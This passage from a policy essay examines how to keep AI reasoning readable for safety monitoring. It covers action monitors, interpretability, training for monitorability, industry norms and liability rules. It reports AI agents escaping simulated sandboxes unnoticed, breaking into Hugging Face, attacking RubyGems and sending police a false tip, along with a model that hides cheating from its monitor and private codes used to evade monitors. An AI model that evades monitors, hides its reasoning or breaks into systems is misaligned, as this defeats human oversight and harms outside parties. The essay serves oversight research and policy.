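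American law does not yet require this. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation must follow. The Internal Revenue Service closed a similar gap in 1964, when it told companies which computer records to keep.

### Adding a substitute

If reasoning becomes unreadable, a monitor can still check an agent's actions. AISI tested this by telling models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it actually made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. It refused in 64 percent of the runs, so the share of all runs that ended in an unnoticed escape was about

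0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16 percent.

AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the public model may behave differently. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Action monitors are therefore worth having, but on this evidence they are getting weaker as models improve.

A substitute also has to be switched on. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the monitors were not running during the tests. Similarly, the video monitor at the Tyler cancer clinic was unplugged.

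#### Is the text too unreliable to matter?

Some critics think readable reasoning offers too little protection to be worth preserving. The Science News report *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Models sometimes leave out what influenced them or justify an answer after choosing it.

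Korbak replies that researchers have overstated the problem by studying tasks for which the model does not need to write anything. On hard tasks the text tends to be more faithful, because the model has to use it. OpenAI's tests support him to some extent, since reading the reasoning usually helped monitors a great deal. The reasoning can therefore be the best warning available even if it is unreliable.

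However, his reply gets weaker as models have less need to write out their reasoning. The evidence supports using written reasoning now, but not assuming it will stay useful.

#### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. It could in principle replace written reasoning, and it would still be available if a model stopped writing its reasoning down. Henry argues that it could also help with a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched, because examining the model's internal activity does not require its cooperation.

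The current evidence is discouraging. Henry searched OpenAI's 51-page report and METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. Their absence is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what specialists say. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length. A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

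The same disanalogy might apply to interpretability. If developers used an interpretability tool's readings to train a model, the model could learn internal patterns that produce inaccurate readings. Developers would have to use the tool only for measurement, as they should with the reasoning text.

For now, interpretability seems more useful as a supplement to reading a model's reasoning, like an electronic gas detector in a house where the gas already has a smell. OpenAI expects to combine the two methods because each has blind spots. It says its monitorability tests could also evaluate monitors that read internal activity, so the two could be compared directly. Until interpretability does as well on such tests, a company that gives up readable reasoning for it would be losing a working warning and relying on an unproven method.

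### Paying for readable reasoning

Britain's grid operator buys inertia that it once got free. Similarly, an AI company can make AI reasoning more readable by running a smaller model that writes more of it out, which takes more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

Suppose a large model uses 100 units of computing per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while a smaller one uses 25 units and needs 5,000 tokens to do nearly as well. The costs are

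100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units

and

25 × 5,000 = 125,000 units.

The company would pay 25 percent more and get five times as much text to monitor. OpenAI's comparison covered maths, science and coding tasks similar to those in training, so the added cost could be higher for other work. The comparison also did not count the extra time users might have to wait.

OpenAI says that deploying models safely may eventually require paying the tax. The grid operator can spread the cost of inertia over all electricity users, but an AI company has to pay for monitorability alone, even though much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face. A competitor that does not pay can therefore charge less. Governments could change this by paying for monitorability in the systems they buy, or by requiring it of every company.

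#### Training for monitorability

In October 2026 Anwar and colleagues reported a method that could lower the price. They train a model so that its reasoning carries more information about what it does next. This sounds like training on how the reasoning looks, but no monitor supplies the reward. The method works roughly like this:

1. The model answers the same prompt n times, which gives n pieces of reasoning and n outputs.
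2. For each output, the program calculates how likely the model would be to produce it after each piece of reasoning.
3. The reward is higher if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the others.

For an output of one token,

reward = ln(probability after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all n).

Suppose there are four attempts. An output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three, so the average is 0.275 and the reward is

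ln(0.8 ÷ 0.275) ≈ 1.07.

If the output is equally likely after all four, the reasoning reveals nothing extra about it, and the reward is ln 1 = 0.

The model could still cheat by inventing a private code in which, for example, "Weasel" means it is about to fake a test. The researchers therefore penalize the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given piece of reasoning. They also cap the reward for text that is already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative text.

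They first tried the method on a model they had trained to write less. On hard science questions, the shorter reasoning had lowered the model's monitorability score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 percent of that loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept 73 percent of the reduction.

The harder test was the small model that had learned to hide its cheating.

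| Version of the model | Attempts that cheated (%) | Attempts that solved the task (%) | Cheating caught (%) | Other attempts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| After it, without the penalty | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| After it, with the penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85 to 17 in every 100 attempts. Most of the drop came from less cheating rather than better detection, since the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the cheating that remained. The monitor's score on OpenAI's measure rose from 0.01 to 0.36, where random flagging would score 0.25.

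This result is promising but not yet a remedy. The model that hid its cheating was small, and the researchers had damaged it themselves. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning. In the science test, though, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its text after adjusting for length. The method also improved the prediction of unsafe behaviour in undamaged models.

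The reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so training does not reward the model for fooling a particular monitor. That makes the method safer than rewarding text that a monitor rates highly, but a developer would still need tests it had never used in training to find out whether the method had worked.

### Protecting the people most exposed

British telephone companies have to provide backup only for people who depend on a landline. The AI equivalent would be stricter monitoring wherever a failure could do the most damage. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives critical national infrastructure, AI safety research and financial services as examples of high-stakes settings.

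A hospital or power company could, for instance, use only agents whose reasoning its own staff can read and store. This would be cheaper than requiring the same of every chatbot, and large customers may have enough bargaining power to insist on it without a new law.

It would not have helped Hugging Face, which was not using the agents that attacked it. Telephone companies have a smaller version of this problem because they may not know which customers have alarms. The people most exposed to harm from AI agents may have no relationship with the developer, so protecting them has to start with the agent. The strictest monitoring should therefore apply to the agents with the most access and ability, including those a company is only testing.

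### Shifting the burden of proof

English courts presumed that Horizon was working, and the subpostmasters could not get the evidence to show otherwise. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI.

They call the Hugging Face break-in a conspiracy, which depends on knowing what the agents planned. Investigators learned that largely from the agents' own writing. If the agents had planned without words, a court might have known what they did but not whether they had misunderstood an instruction or deliberately worked around it. That difference could matter when the court decides whether the developer should have foreseen the harm.

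If a developer used an agent whose reasoning nobody could read, and the agent caused serious harm, a law could require the developer to prove that it had taken proper care. Schulz's safety case would place a similar burden of proof on the developer before deployment. Either approach would avoid the Horizon problem.

If innocent-looking reasoning helps a company in court, the company has a motive to train its models to write it. A sensible rule would therefore give more weight to independent logs, preserved models and outside tests than to the reasoning itself. Baroness Levitt objected to a stricter rule for computer evidence because most of it is uncontroversial. Her objection also applies here, so the burden should shift only for serious harm.

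Current reporting law does much less. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says legislators wrote this definition for complete AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. It finds that only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face incident. A break-in that reveals a serious loss of control might therefore not have to be reported if it does little damage.

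### The Forum's four norms

In the absence of such a law, the most specific shared proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published on 27 January, recommends four norms:

1. Develop standard tests of monitorability, publish them and report the results "as appropriate".
2. All else equal, prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".
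3. All else equal, prefer designs that have to write out long reasoning, until interpretability gives similar insight.
4. Treat monitorability as a key safety feature. A developer might, for example, reject a change that slightly improves a model but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

The Forum says that other considerations may override these norms. Its main example is process supervision (feedback on a model's individual steps), which could be worth some loss of monitorability.

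That exception is reasonable. The phrase "all else equal" is a bigger problem, because a company considers a new design when it has some other advantage. The gas rule would have achieved little if it had only required suppliers to prefer gas with a smell, all else equal.

The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' internal reasoning, since public attention might push them to clean it up. This protects the reasoning from one kind of pressure, but it prevents outsiders from checking the scores companies report. Giving an auditor or a government institute confidential access could solve both problems.

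Monitorability training fits awkwardly with the second norm. The Forum advises developers, where appropriate, to train reasoning only to improve outputs and actions, but Anwar and colleagues train it to be informative. A better norm would prohibit companies from training with rewards from the monitors and tests they rely on, while allowing research on methods that do not use them.

#### What Astra did to the third norm

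The norm on designs was about seven months old when The Information reported, in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning the number of dependent steps per token, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

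If that is right, Astra still has to write out long reasoning, though perhaps less of it. A chain of 50,000 dependent steps needs at least 500 tokens at 100 steps per token, or 250 at 200 steps per token. Because the Forum did not set a maximum depth, OpenAI could reasonably say such a design meets the norm, while its critics could say the norm should have prevented it.

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, was more worried about what comes next. He wrote that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could greatly increase the repetition and make the reasoning impossible to monitor. A limit on depth would address this directly. The disanalogy would also weaken such a limit less than it weakens most rules about text, because an inspector could check a model's design without relying on anything the model writes. However, the limit would not stop models from doing more within the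 same number of layers.

#### What companies have promised

OpenAI has promised to report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also aims to avoid putting strong direct pressure on the reasoning during training. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Pachocki has said the company is committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable.

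The condition on the reporting promise matters because a company would be most likely to stop relying on written reasoning when that reasoning had become hard to monitor, which is when outsiders would most need the results. Keeping an unconditional promise would take little extra work, since OpenAI already has the tests.

### Visible harm, number of parties and pace

The harm at New London was obvious, and Texas adopted an odorant rule within months. Harm from unreadable reasoning is more likely to be hard to trace, as it is when an audit trail is missing. O'Keefe and Winter report that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and that independent researchers discovered the attack only later. They also describe Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department. People can notice incidents like these without learning whether readable reasoning would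 have prevented them, so public pressure may not lead to the right remedy.

The number of parties is a further obstacle. One state legislature could require an odorant in Texas, and one operator could buy inertia for Britain. Readable reasoning depends on every company that builds leading models, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Suppose six companies each have a 90 percent chance of keeping a voluntary norm for a year, independently of one another. The chance that all six keep it is

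0.9⁶ ≈ 53 percent.

In practice the companies do not decide independently, because when one departs, the others have a reason to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI safety, made this argument after the reports about Astra. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026) quotes him as saying that laws might be necessary to prevent a "race to the bottom".

A partial agreement would still be useful. Gas odorant protects a supplier's customers even if other suppliers don't add it, and a company's monitor can catch a dangerous agent there even if a competitor has no monitor. International agreement matters most for the rules that reduce performance the most. Independent logs and published tests reduce it much less, so one country or company could start with those.

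The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. American engineers had almost two decades between the first stench experiments and the Texas rule, and the building code took even longer to respond to engineered joists. AI models' unwritten reasoning improved sharply with a single release, Astra. New editions of building codes come out every few years, and several generations of models could appear in between. A rule for AI reasoning would therefore need to require new tests whenever a company trains a substantially more capable model, before staff begin using it as an agent.
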